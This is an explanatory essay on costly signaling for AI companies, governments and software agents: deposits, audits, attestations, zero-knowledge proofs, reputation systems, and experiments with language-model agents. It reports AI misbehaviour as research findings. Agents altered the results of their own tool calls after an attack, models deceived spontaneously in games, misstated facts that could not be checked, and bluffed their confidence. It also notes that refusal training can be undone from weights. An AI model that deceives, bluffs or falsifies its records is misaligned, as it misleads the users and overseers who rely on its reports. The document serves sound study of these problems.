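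As with the employer who checks expense claims, cheating stops paying once discovery is likely enough. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by secretly continuing to train a model it had promised to pause, and would lose $500 million in lawsuits and canceled contracts if the public found out. Cheating pays if the chance of discovery is 5 percent, but not if evaluators raise it to 30 percent. Evaluators can deter cheating without punishing anyone themselves, by making an existing penalty more likely.

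This works only if the evaluators can choose what to examine and can publish what they find. If they need the company's permission for either, or the company can dismiss them for an unwelcome report, they may barely change the chance of discovery. The company can also reverse its pledges, but expelling its evaluators would arouse suspicion, so the arrangement is somewhat harder to abandon than a pause that nobody can observe.

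On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The signatures are weak evidence about any one company, because careless companies could sign as easily as careful ones. This is a pooling equilibrium if refusing would have made a company look worse than the rest. The companies may sincerely want common standards, want to calm the public after a summer of accidents, or hope that a voluntary accord will make a binding law less likely.

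The audits could be more informative than the signatures. If the auditors report the same facts about every company, the public can compare the results without guessing at anyone's motives. But if each company chooses its own auditor and keeps the findings private, a careless company risks little by taking part.

### Signals between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments give up little by talking, and either can stop. They may want to reduce the danger, reassure the public after the recent accidents, or influence international rules before others write them.

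An incident channel can be useful even if its messages are cheap talk. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident, neither government wants a war over it, so both benefit from an honest explanation. CSET makes a similar point about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The channel is less useful when the two governments' interests conflict, such as on how far ahead their secret projects are.

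Patell and Guest add that regular talks let each side notice when the other's intentions change, and give both a place to negotiate stronger commitments. Whether such talks should be public is less clear. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that a successful public peace offer can lead to lasting trust, but that a failed one can make everyone suspicious of later offers. Private talks avoid that danger but can't build trust among people who never hear about them.

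A sincere, costly signal can still fail if the receiver misunderstands it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested sunk-cost and hands-tying signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both kinds worked, but how credible a member found them depended on the member's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. A Chinese official who already expects American aggression may therefore see OpenAI's pause as a trick or a sign of technical trouble.

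Foreign officials may also attribute a company's actions to its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo, as part of American state power. A new model from a private company could look like a threat from the US government, and a promise from that government could seem empty if American companies appear to ignore it.

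Automation makes intentions harder to read. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* mentions research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving when an AI system causes a deadly accident than when a person does, because they want to punish the rival for leaving the decision to a machine. An honest message that the attack was unintended might then fail to calm the other side.

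Inspections could replace some of this guesswork, but they would have to show more than an audit of a single company does. Patell and Guest consider guarantees that would make abuse impossible, such as AI systems built to refuse to help attack another country. A rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about have this limit and that nobody has removed it since the inspection. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests.

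The rival would also need to know that no other system exists in a secret data center. To rule this out, inspectors might have to track large numbers of AI chips throughout the United States, and the government would worry that the inspectors were learning how to build better models. Even with perfect inspections, a system that refuses to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help.

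## Signals that artificial agents could use

A software agent that hires another agent over the internet usually sees only the other agent's messages, whereas arms inspectors can visit a data center. Suppose a publisher's agent needs a technical manual translated into Portuguese, and an unfamiliar agent offers to translate it and check every page against the original. The offer is fluent and mentions details of the manual, but that is no longer evidence of effort, as with job applications since ChatGPT.

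Other signals that people rely on work less well for software. An operator, the person or company that runs an agent, can start a thousand copies as easily as one and have them recommend each other. After a complaint, the operator can register the agent under a new name. The operator usually pays any fine, so a fine changes the agent's behavior only if the operator then changes the agent.

The customer also has to ask whether a signal reveals the type of the model, the agent or the operator. A translation may be bad because the underlying model is weak in Portuguese, because the agent has poor instructions, or because the operator told it to skip the checks. Test scores describe the model, past jobs describe the agent as it worked at the time, and a deposit mainly shows how much the operator trusts the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity link its operator,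 service address, model version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behavior. Otherwise, an operator could build a good reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

### How large a deposit must be

Suppose skipping the page checks saves the operator $10, and customers find out 20 percent of the time. The operator leaves a deposit with a third party and forfeits it if someone proves that the agent skipped the checks. With *G* for the gain from lying, *D* for the deposit and *p* for the chance of detection, lying doesn't pay when

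*p* × *D* > *G*

The deposit must therefore exceed $50.

An honest operator can also lose the deposit if the judge makes a mistake. At an error rate of 1 percent, a $50 deposit costs an honest operator about 50 cents per job on average. The operator will accept this only if it earns more than that from the job. With *H* for its earnings and *e* for the error rate, the deposit must satisfy

*G*/*p* < *D* < *H*/*e*

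If an honest operator earns $3 per job, any deposit between $50 and $300 deters lying without driving honest operators away. If customers caught only 1 percent of lies, the deposit would have to exceed $1,000, and an honest operator would expect to lose $10 on a job that earns $3, so no deposit would work.

These sums assume that a liar who forfeits the deposit keeps the $10. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models audits in which a detected lie brings no gain. If true and false reports also cost the same to write, the condition is the same as for the employer who checks expense claims, and the deposit only has to exceed $40.

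Each job also needs its own deposit. If a single $50 deposit backs 100 copies of the agent working at once, skipping the checks on all 100 jobs saves $1,000 and loses at most $50.

### Who decides that an agent broke its word

The customer gains from a guilty verdict if the deposit goes to the customer, and the operator often holds the only records. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that relies on neither party's word:

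1. The agent's provider writes a promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "email only the addresses on this list". It puts money into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed conditions.
2. Recording software logs each action the agent takes. After every action, it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user, so that nobody can later change the log unnoticed.
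3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond.
4. An independent verifier checks the log against the hashes and applies the rule. If the agent broke it, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the provider gets the bond. A provider that doesn't supply a matching log within three days loses the case.

The hashes are a sensible precaution. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed.

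In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one and raised false alarms in 6.7 percent of the others. At those rates, deterring a violation that would gain the provider $10 would require a deposit of about $16, and an honest provider would expect to lose about $1.05 per run if somebody filed a claim after every alarm. Better records helped most in simulated airline and retail customer service, where detection rose from 18 to 60 percent when the agent had to record customers' consent and similar facts in a fixed format instead of in conversation. The deposit required for the same $10 gain would fall from $56 to $17.

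Deliberate cheating by a provider would be harder to detect than the violations behind these figures, which came from agents' mistakes and outsiders' attacks. A dishonest provider can study the rule in advance and choose violations that the rule misses. No deposit is large enough to deter those violations, because the chance of detection is zero. The system also depends on the provider installing the recording software honestly. And a provider that knows how to trigger a violation can file claims against itself and take back the money before its customers claim it.

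No fixed rule can tell whether a translation reads well. *TRUST* (2026) describes human auditors who vote on such questions and have money at stake themselves. An auditor earns a reward *R* for a correct vote and may lose a penalty *P* for an incorrect one, so an honest auditor expects to earn

(1 − *ε*)*R* − *ε* × *s* × *P*

where *ε* is the auditor's error rate and *s* is the chance that an error leads to a penalty. With a $1 reward, a $10 penalty, 5 percent errors and *s* at 20 percent, that is 85 cents per vote. But a vote counts as correct if it agrees with the consensus, so an auditor who notices a flaw that everyone else missed may pay a penalty for being right.

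### Showing which model produced an answer

A company that sells answers from an expensive model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. An attestation makes this hard to hide. With secure hardware, it can work as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in a chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine loads its software and model, the chip computes a hash of them. Changing a single weight, one of the model's billions of internal numbers, would change the hash.
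3. The customer sends a question with a random number. The machine returns the answer and a signature that covers the hash, the random number, the question and the answer. The random number shows that the signature is new.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the promised model.

The machine runs the model as usual and adds a signature, so the extra computation is small. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key from one chip can sign false statements.

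A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It lets a provider prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing secrets such as the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof among the layers of the neural network:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and publishes a hash of the result after each layer.
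3. For each layer, it proves that the result follows from the previous result and the committed weights. Different machines can work on different layers at the same time.
4. The customer checks the proofs, makes sure that each layer starts where the one before it ended, and compares the commitment with the announced model's.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds, and producing one is the slow step. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a general-purpose proof system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For the 13-billion-parameter version, a specialized system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. Multiplying those two times by the 2,000 tokens of a long answer gives 23 and 18 days, and *DiFR* calls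 such proofs impractical. The multiplication probably overstates the time, because a provider needs to commit to the same weights only once, and a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass.

Later figures are lower but still far above the time a model takes to answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove the processing of 512 tokens, for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The systems and tasks differ, so these numbers give only a rough idea of progress.

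*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also tests a much faster method. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation but reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. Checking one path can miss a false value elsewhere, so this method works best with a deposit that the provider loses when a check fails.

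### What an attestation leaves open

A good attestation is close to an index, because a dishonest provider could not forge one without breaking the cryptography or the chip. But it proves only what it covers, so an operator could run the promised model with a hidden instruction to recommend the operator's own hotels. To rule this out, the attestation would have to cover the instructions too, and the customer would have to see them.

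Even then, the proof would show only that the computer had calculated the model's output correctly. A model that tends to cheat can produce a valid proof every time it cheats. Similarly, an attestation identifies a model but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy.

If an evaluator has tested a model with a certain hash, an attestation can show that the same model is answering now. Easy copying is an advantage here, because one careful test can count for every exact copy, whereas testing one human translator reveals little about another.

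### Promises written as code

An agent that runs a short, readable program can show what it will do as well as what it is. Suppose two companies' agents could exchange data. Each company loses $2 in sales by sharing its own data and gains $3 from receiving the other's. Both would gain $1 from an exchange, but each would gain $3 by receiving data and sending none, so the promise "I will share if you do" is cheap talk.

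Two agents deciding whether to share with each other could each publish their program, with a rule to share only if the other agent runs an identical one. Two agents with this program share with each other, and neither gives anything away to an agent with different code. Each needs an attestation that the other is running the program it published, and a guarantee that the other agent's operator can't override it. The rule is also fragile, because even an extra space makes two programs different.

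A smart contract can achieve the same result more simply. Each agent deposits the key to its encrypted data, and the contract either releases both keys or returns both, so neither company can take the other's key without giving up its own. But the contract can't check whether the data is worth anything.

Binding commitments also make threats credible. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $50. A buyer's agent that cannot pay more than $60 may force the price down. But if the seller's agent also cannot accept less than $80, there is no sale, even though both sides could have gained from one.

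Publishing a neural network's weights reveals much less than publishing a readable program. Researchers can identify some of what a network represents internally, but they cannot yet read its plans from billions of numbers, and its behavior also depends on future inputs. A customer can instead test the model on sample jobs. If it never cheats in 1,000 jobs chosen at random, the customer can be 95 percent confident that it cheats in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such jobs. But a model that cheats only on jobs worth more than $1 million would pass if the sample included no jobs that large.

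### Why newcomers must pay or wait

An agent's past conduct is easier to judge than its weights, as long as the agent can't escape its record by changing its name. Suppose an established agent earns $5 a job and could make an extra $40 by cheating once. If customers trusted newcomers just as much, it could cheat, take a new name and go on earning $5 a job. If newcomers get only small jobs that pay $1, each of these jobs costs the cheat $4 in lost earnings, so cheating loses money if newcomers must do more than ten of them before earning the full rate. An entry fee of more than $40 would have the same effect.

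Easy name changes hurt honest newcomers, who look the same as cheats starting over. In Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's model, from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first, and no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. Entry fees let customers trust newcomers immediately but exclude newcomers who expect to earn little.

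If each new name carries a fee, an honest agent pays it once, while a cheat pays again every time it changes its name. Over 100 jobs, a $40 fee costs an honest agent 40 cents per job, but an agent created for one afternoon's work may earn less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick also considered names that are free but can't be replaced, which personhood credentials could provide for operators.

A good record also gives an agent more to steal, because customers trust it with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) combines this temptation with the cost of a new identity and a deposit. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 for a 5 percent fee, could steal all of it, and would have to spend $50 to start again. Tying up money in a deposit costs it 2 percent. If it considers only the current period, stealing nets $950 minus the deposit, and honest work nets $50 minus 2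 percent of the deposit. The deposit must therefore exceed about $918, which costs an honest agent about $18, more than a third of its fee. Expected future business would reduce the deposit needed, but only if the agent could not quickly win that business back under a new name.

### Registries, signatures and payments in 2026

Agents can already register identities and collect reviews through ERC-8004, a proposed standard whose registries launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with a working service address. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 identities on 26 networks and finds that the number of identities poorly predicts how much agents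 use the review system. One network has 62 percent of the identities but only 2 percent of the reviews.

The reviews are poor evidence of quality. Xiong and colleagues found that the median cost of manipulating an agent's reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. They flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as likely Sybil identities. Without those reviewers, 87 percent of the rated agents on one blockchain would have no valid reviews. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98 percent of the reviews include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. An identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so someone could buy a good record and then cheat. The standard includes a third registry for attestations and other independent checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it.

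Payments are weaker evidence of real customers when the money can return to the payer. Agents use x402, a payment system launched in May 2025, to pay for data and computing in digital dollars. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on one blockchain over 280 days. They classified 21 percent of the payments as fictitious because the money went back to the payer or circulated in a closed group. Another 64 percent stayed within groups of linked accounts, some of which may be legitimate platforms that manage many users' agents. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service they could name. The companies that process the payments cover the transaction fees, so an operator can make an agent look busy almost for free.

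Agents can also sign their requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, specifies how an agent publishes a key at a web address and signs each request, so that a website can recognize an agent it has dealt with before. A valid signature does not show who operates the agent or whether it means well, and the draft does not prevent an agent from switching to a new address. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's signed identity too.

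Cloudflare, which protects many websites, already accepts signed agents, but few agents seem to sign. Of the 30 that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed, and six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that a voluntary system doesn't help against agents that choose not to identify themselves. Websites could treat unsigned visitors with suspicion, but a missing signature is evidence against an agent only when most honest agents could easily sign.

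Card companies link an agent to a person or business they already know. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, a Mastercard product introduced in June 2026 lets businesses give their agents credentials with spending limits and shows merchants which business an agent represents. Mastercard and Ant International have tested it in Singapore, and an agent bought a cup of coffee in a separate live purchase. The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* reports that the three companies began work on a common "Know-Your-Agent" framework in September. Such a system makes it harder for an operator to discard its name, but permission to spend money doesn't show that an agent will spend it well.

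| Signal | What it proves | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The operator expects the agent to pass the judge's checks | The operator, through tied-up money and wrongful forfeits | Lies are hard to detect, the judge is biased, or one deposit backs many jobs |
| Secure-hardware attestation | Which model and software ran | The provider, for suitable chips | Someone extracts a chip's key, or the model itself behaves badly |
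| Zero-knowledge proof | A given model computed this output from this input | The provider, in computing time | Proofs take too long, or leave out hidden instructions |
| Published program | How the agent will respond in each case | The operator, who gives up secrecy and flexibility | The operator runs or substitutes other code |
| Smart contract | A payment or exchange will follow a fixed rule | Both parties, who lock up money or data | The rule depends on facts that the contract can't check |
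| Track record | Past conduct under one name | Newcomers, through fees or low earnings | Operators buy reviews, sell names or swap models |
| Signed request | The sender holds a particular key | The operator, very little | The operator abandons the key, or a script uses it |
| Card credential | A known customer authorized the agent to spend | The card network and the business, for checks and controls | The agent makes a bad purchase within its limits |

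## Experiments with language-model agents

A deposit keeps an agent honest only if the prospect of losing it changes what the agent does. In Spence's model, workers weigh a signal's cost against its benefit. In Grafen's, natural selection favors animals, such as peacocks, whose signals best balance the two. A language model has learned to continue text and follow instructions, so telling it in a prompt what a lie would cost may or may not change its behavior.

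### Lying when talk is free

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight models play two-player games with two possible moves. The model chose a move and wrote the other player a message, and then the other player chose. Nobody told the models to deceive. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if the model claimed the move it had not chosen.

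In the main game, one player won whatever the other lost, so a player could benefit from lying. In two comparison versions, lying could not help, because either all payoffs were zero or the other player had already moved. A further version included a reminder that lying is morally wrong. Each model played each version 144 times.

| Share of games with a deceptive message | Lying can pay | All payoffs zero | Other player has moved | Moral reminder |
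|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 19% | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70b | 49% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

Most models lied mainly when a lie could help them, as theory predicts for free messages. They also lied in 15 percent of games in which both players would have gained most by cooperating. In nearly all of these games, they announced the cooperative move and then played the safe one. The experiment's main weakness is that the senders had no hidden type and could send messages for free, so it does not show what would make their messages credible.

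Models respond to each other's free messages. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that their decisions depended on numbers sent by other models but not on random numbers presented in the same way. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that a free one-sentence message before each round cut the rate at which four small models switched moves from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. A costly signal therefore has to improve on free messages, not just on no messages at all.

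### Contracts and mediators

Newer models still take advantage of a partner when nothing stops them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four games that reward selfish play. In one game, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns nothing. When the models played these games only once, all six defected in every game.

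Tewolde and colleagues then compared four remedies: playing repeatedly with one partner, playing with changing partners whose past moves are visible, handing the decision to a mediator, and signing a contract. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation in repeated play fell drastically when partners kept changing.

A contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. The defector would keep only 1, while cooperating would earn 2 whatever the other player does. The payment is a contingent cost, like a forfeited deposit. A mediator could also play on the players' behalf, cooperating if both delegate to it and defecting if only one does. A player who doesn't delegate when the other does would then earn at most 1 instead of 2.

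The models' success with contracts suggests that they can respond to binding penalties. But no player in these games had a hidden type, so the experiment does not show whether a model would treat another agent's offer to sign a contract as evidence of good intentions.

### Claims that a receiver can check

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language-model agents in a game called MixTalk. The sender privately sees 12 or 24 facts about, say, a used car, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Half of the facts are checkable, such as the service record, and the rest are not, such as how gently the owner drove. The sender chooses which facts to mention and what to claim about them. The receiver can make a few checks, between two and four in the 12-fact game, and then estimates all the facts.

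Receivers earn more for accurate estimates but pay for each check. Senders gain when receivers' estimates are high for some facts and accurate for others. Senders also pay a fee for every claim, but the fee doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so only the risk of detection discourages lying. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its entire reward for persuasion.

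Suppose an honest sender would earn 0.60 and a lie about one fact would add 0.08. Under the rule for checking expense claims, the lie raises the sender's expected earnings only if the chance of detection is below 0.08/0.68, or about 12 percent. A receiver that randomly checked three of six checkable facts would examine the false one half the time. The sender would therefore gain from lying about a checkable fact only if the check is unreliable or the receiver is unlikely to make it.

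Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 games of each size. The table's misstatement scores come from the smaller game and reflect both how far a claim was from the truth and how much the fact mattered. The payoffs are averages over both sizes.

| Model | Misstatement of checkable facts | Misstatement of uncheckable facts | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
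| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

GPT-5-mini came closest to the prediction because it lied mostly where nobody could check. Kimi's bolder lies helped it in the smaller game, but receivers caught more of them in the larger one. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit that description, but GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles. Five models are also too few to establish the pattern.

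In MixTalk, receivers hardly punished senders for leaving out a fact. They assumed its value was close to average, whereas unraveling would require them to assume the worst. This was partly reasonable, because claims cost money and senders have no way to prove half of the facts.

Mahmud and colleagues also changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. Without fees or checks, Grok lied much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact that Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying about checkable facts and left out unfavorable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic verification and least accurate without fees or checks. Theory predicts this order, but the result comes from a single pair of models. Because the fees and checks were removed together, the experiment also does not show which of them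 had limited Grok's lying.

Grok was an accurate receiver but spent too much on checks. Mahmud and colleagues told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each claim, and its payoff in the larger game rose by 6.5 percent.

### Reasons that a receiver can audit

Bańka and Chudziak had GPT-4.1 play both a trader and a risk manager who approves or rejects trades. The trader could attach up to four checkable claims, for example that the trade's risk was within the limit. In the comparison condition, the manager saw only the trade. With claims, the manager approved more than 96 percent of borderline trades that obeyed the limits, compared with at most 9 percent without. At an audit rate of 30 percent, the two players together earned 1.61 per borderline trade with claims and 0.13 without.

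Bańka and Chudziak built much of this difference into the game, since its rules made the manager reject borderline trades that came without claims. The manager also approved trades with claims just as reliably when it never audited the claims, so the threat of an audit can't explain the approvals.

A second experiment varied the incentives but kept the audit rate the same. The rule for expense claims gives the chance of detection that would deter a lie, if we ignore the small cost of writing the claims.

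| Reward for approval | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection needed | Audit failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% |

When 30 percent of trades are audited, the actual chance of detection is at most 30 percent. Lying should therefore benefit an agent when the penalty is 1 or 2, but not when it is 4 and audits are thorough. Yet the audit failure rate barely changed. This rate is an imperfect measure of lying, because a trade can also fail an audit by breaking a limit.

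No audits failed when auditors checked only one claim, but 26 percent failed when they checked all four. If a quarter of full audits find a fault, checking one of the four claims at random should find it in at least 6 percent of audits. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that random spot checks deter false claims. But some faults may appear only when an auditor compares several claims, in which case a single check would miss the lies rather than deter them.

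### Confidence as a signal

When a coding assistant reports that it is 85 percent sure of success, the user can't test the claim before handing over the work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns 0.10 whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent succeeds at 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. Success is worth 1 to the user, who can also do the task herself at a cost of 0.50, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success exceeds 60 percent. Only the agent knows whether a task is easy, and it reports either high or low confidence. If the user does the task herself, she doesn't find out how the agent would have performed.

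The agent risks only its reputation by bluffing. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium even over two rounds, because a user who expected honest reports would blame a failure on bad luck, and bluffing would not hurt the agent's reputation.

In theory, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure should bluff on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, an agent that bluffs gains the current fee but has an 85 percent chance of losing the next one. It should then bluff every time only if the current fee matters more than 0.85 times as much as the next. Otherwise it should bluff some of the time, as in other hybrid equilibria.

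Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and told the model its true chance of success. A formula that correctly updates beliefs took the place of a human user. The model's 3,999 reports expressed high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones.

Such reports still carry some information. If 80 percent of an agent's tasks are easy, a task with a high report has about an 88 percent chance of being easy. If only 20 percent are easy and the agent bluffs just as often, that chance is about 30 percent, and the user should do the work herself.

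The model bluffed less than theory predicts. When the current fee mattered most, it bluffed on 72 percent of hard tasks, where theory predicts it always would. It also became more cautious when future fees mattered more, even where its reputation was safe. One reason was that it underestimated the user's trust. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68 percent on average. It chose the report that was more profitable by its own estimates 95 percent of the time.

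On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points inside it. Its confidence also differed less between right and wrong answers inside the game, by 14 points instead of 29.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68 percent of the gains from delegation because of the bluffing in the main experiment. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest. But the prompt called the model "strategic" and told it to maximize its payoff, so the experiment measures how well one model acts on a reason to lie, not how often it would lie unprompted.

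### Whether stated payoffs are costs

In signaling theory, a cost only has to make a sender less willing to send a message. The fees and penalties in these experiments were just numbers in a prompt, so no model lost anything, but a stated penalty can still serve as a cost if raising it changes what the model does.

The evidence is mixed by that standard. Setting all payoffs to zero cut deception from 19 to 6 percent in Taylor and Bergen's games, and gpt-oss-120b usually followed its own estimates of what each report would earn. But changing the penalties hardly affected Bańka and Chudziak's trader. Lorè and colleagues included a game in which one move has the higher payoff whatever the other player does. When Qwen 2.5 7B agents played it without messages, both players still kept alternating between the two moves in 591 of 600 matches.

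The wording of a prompt can affect a model's behavior as much as the payoffs do. A reminder that lying is wrong eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's deception without changing any reward. An experimenter who changes a payoff should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same.

If an operator trained its agent on actual profits, forfeited deposits would influence the agent's behavior much as natural selection influences a peacock's. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a related process in which models that earned more became more common, and found that cooperation increased under their four remedies.

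Models may also repeat answers from textbooks, which discuss many of these games at length. Taylor and Bergen acknowledge this possibility but think their version with messages is much less likely to appear in training data. Lorè and colleagues left out the games' names, although a model might recognize the payoffs anyway. The Confidence Game is less familiar. The model's caution when its reputation was safe could come from a rule of thumb about protecting reputation, or from the mistaken estimates Arghal and colleagues describe.

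### A direct test

None of these experiments charges high-quality and low-quality senders different prices for the same message, and no other 2026 experiment with language models appears to do so. Such an experiment could adapt the one that Számadó and colleagues ran with students in Budapest. A third of the senders are high-quality and the rest are low-quality. Each can stay silent for free or send a meaningless symbol at a price that everyone knows. Acceptance is worth 12 to any sender. The receiver earns a fixed amount for accepting a high-quality sender or rejecting a low-quality one, and nothing for a mistake.

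| Price for high quality | Price for low quality | Most informative outcome in theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Receivers learn nothing useful |
| 15 | 15 | Nobody sends the symbol |
| 2 | 15 | Only high-quality senders send it |
| −2 | 15 | Only high-quality senders send it, and they earn 2 by doing so |
| 2 | 5 | Half of low-quality senders bluff, and receivers accept 42% of symbols |
| 2 | 10 | Half of low-quality senders bluff, and receivers accept 83% of symbols |
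| 15 | 2 | Nobody sends it, because receivers would reject it |

A negative price tests whether signals can be honest when honest senders would choose them even with no receiver. Raising the price for low-quality senders from 5 to 10 applies the test suggested for the Sidney game, and this test can distinguish a hybrid equilibrium from a general dislike of lying. The last treatment would reveal a receiver that has only learned that expensive signals are honest. In most of these treatments, receivers could also settle into ignoring the symbol, so the models would need many rounds to adjust.

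A second version could replace stated prices with real effort. A strong and a weak model would both claim to be good at a kind of programming task, and could solve sample problems to support the claim. Each attempt would use part of a limited computing budget that the model also needs for later work, so the weak model would use more of its budget to produce the same evidence. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyzes a similar choice in theory. Hard evidence can deter impostors while burdening honest senders less than polished documents would, if it burdens impostors enough relative to honest senders.

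Both versions need a control group in which messages are free. They also need senders and receivers from different model families, because two copies of one model might understand each other through their shared training, whatever the signal costs.
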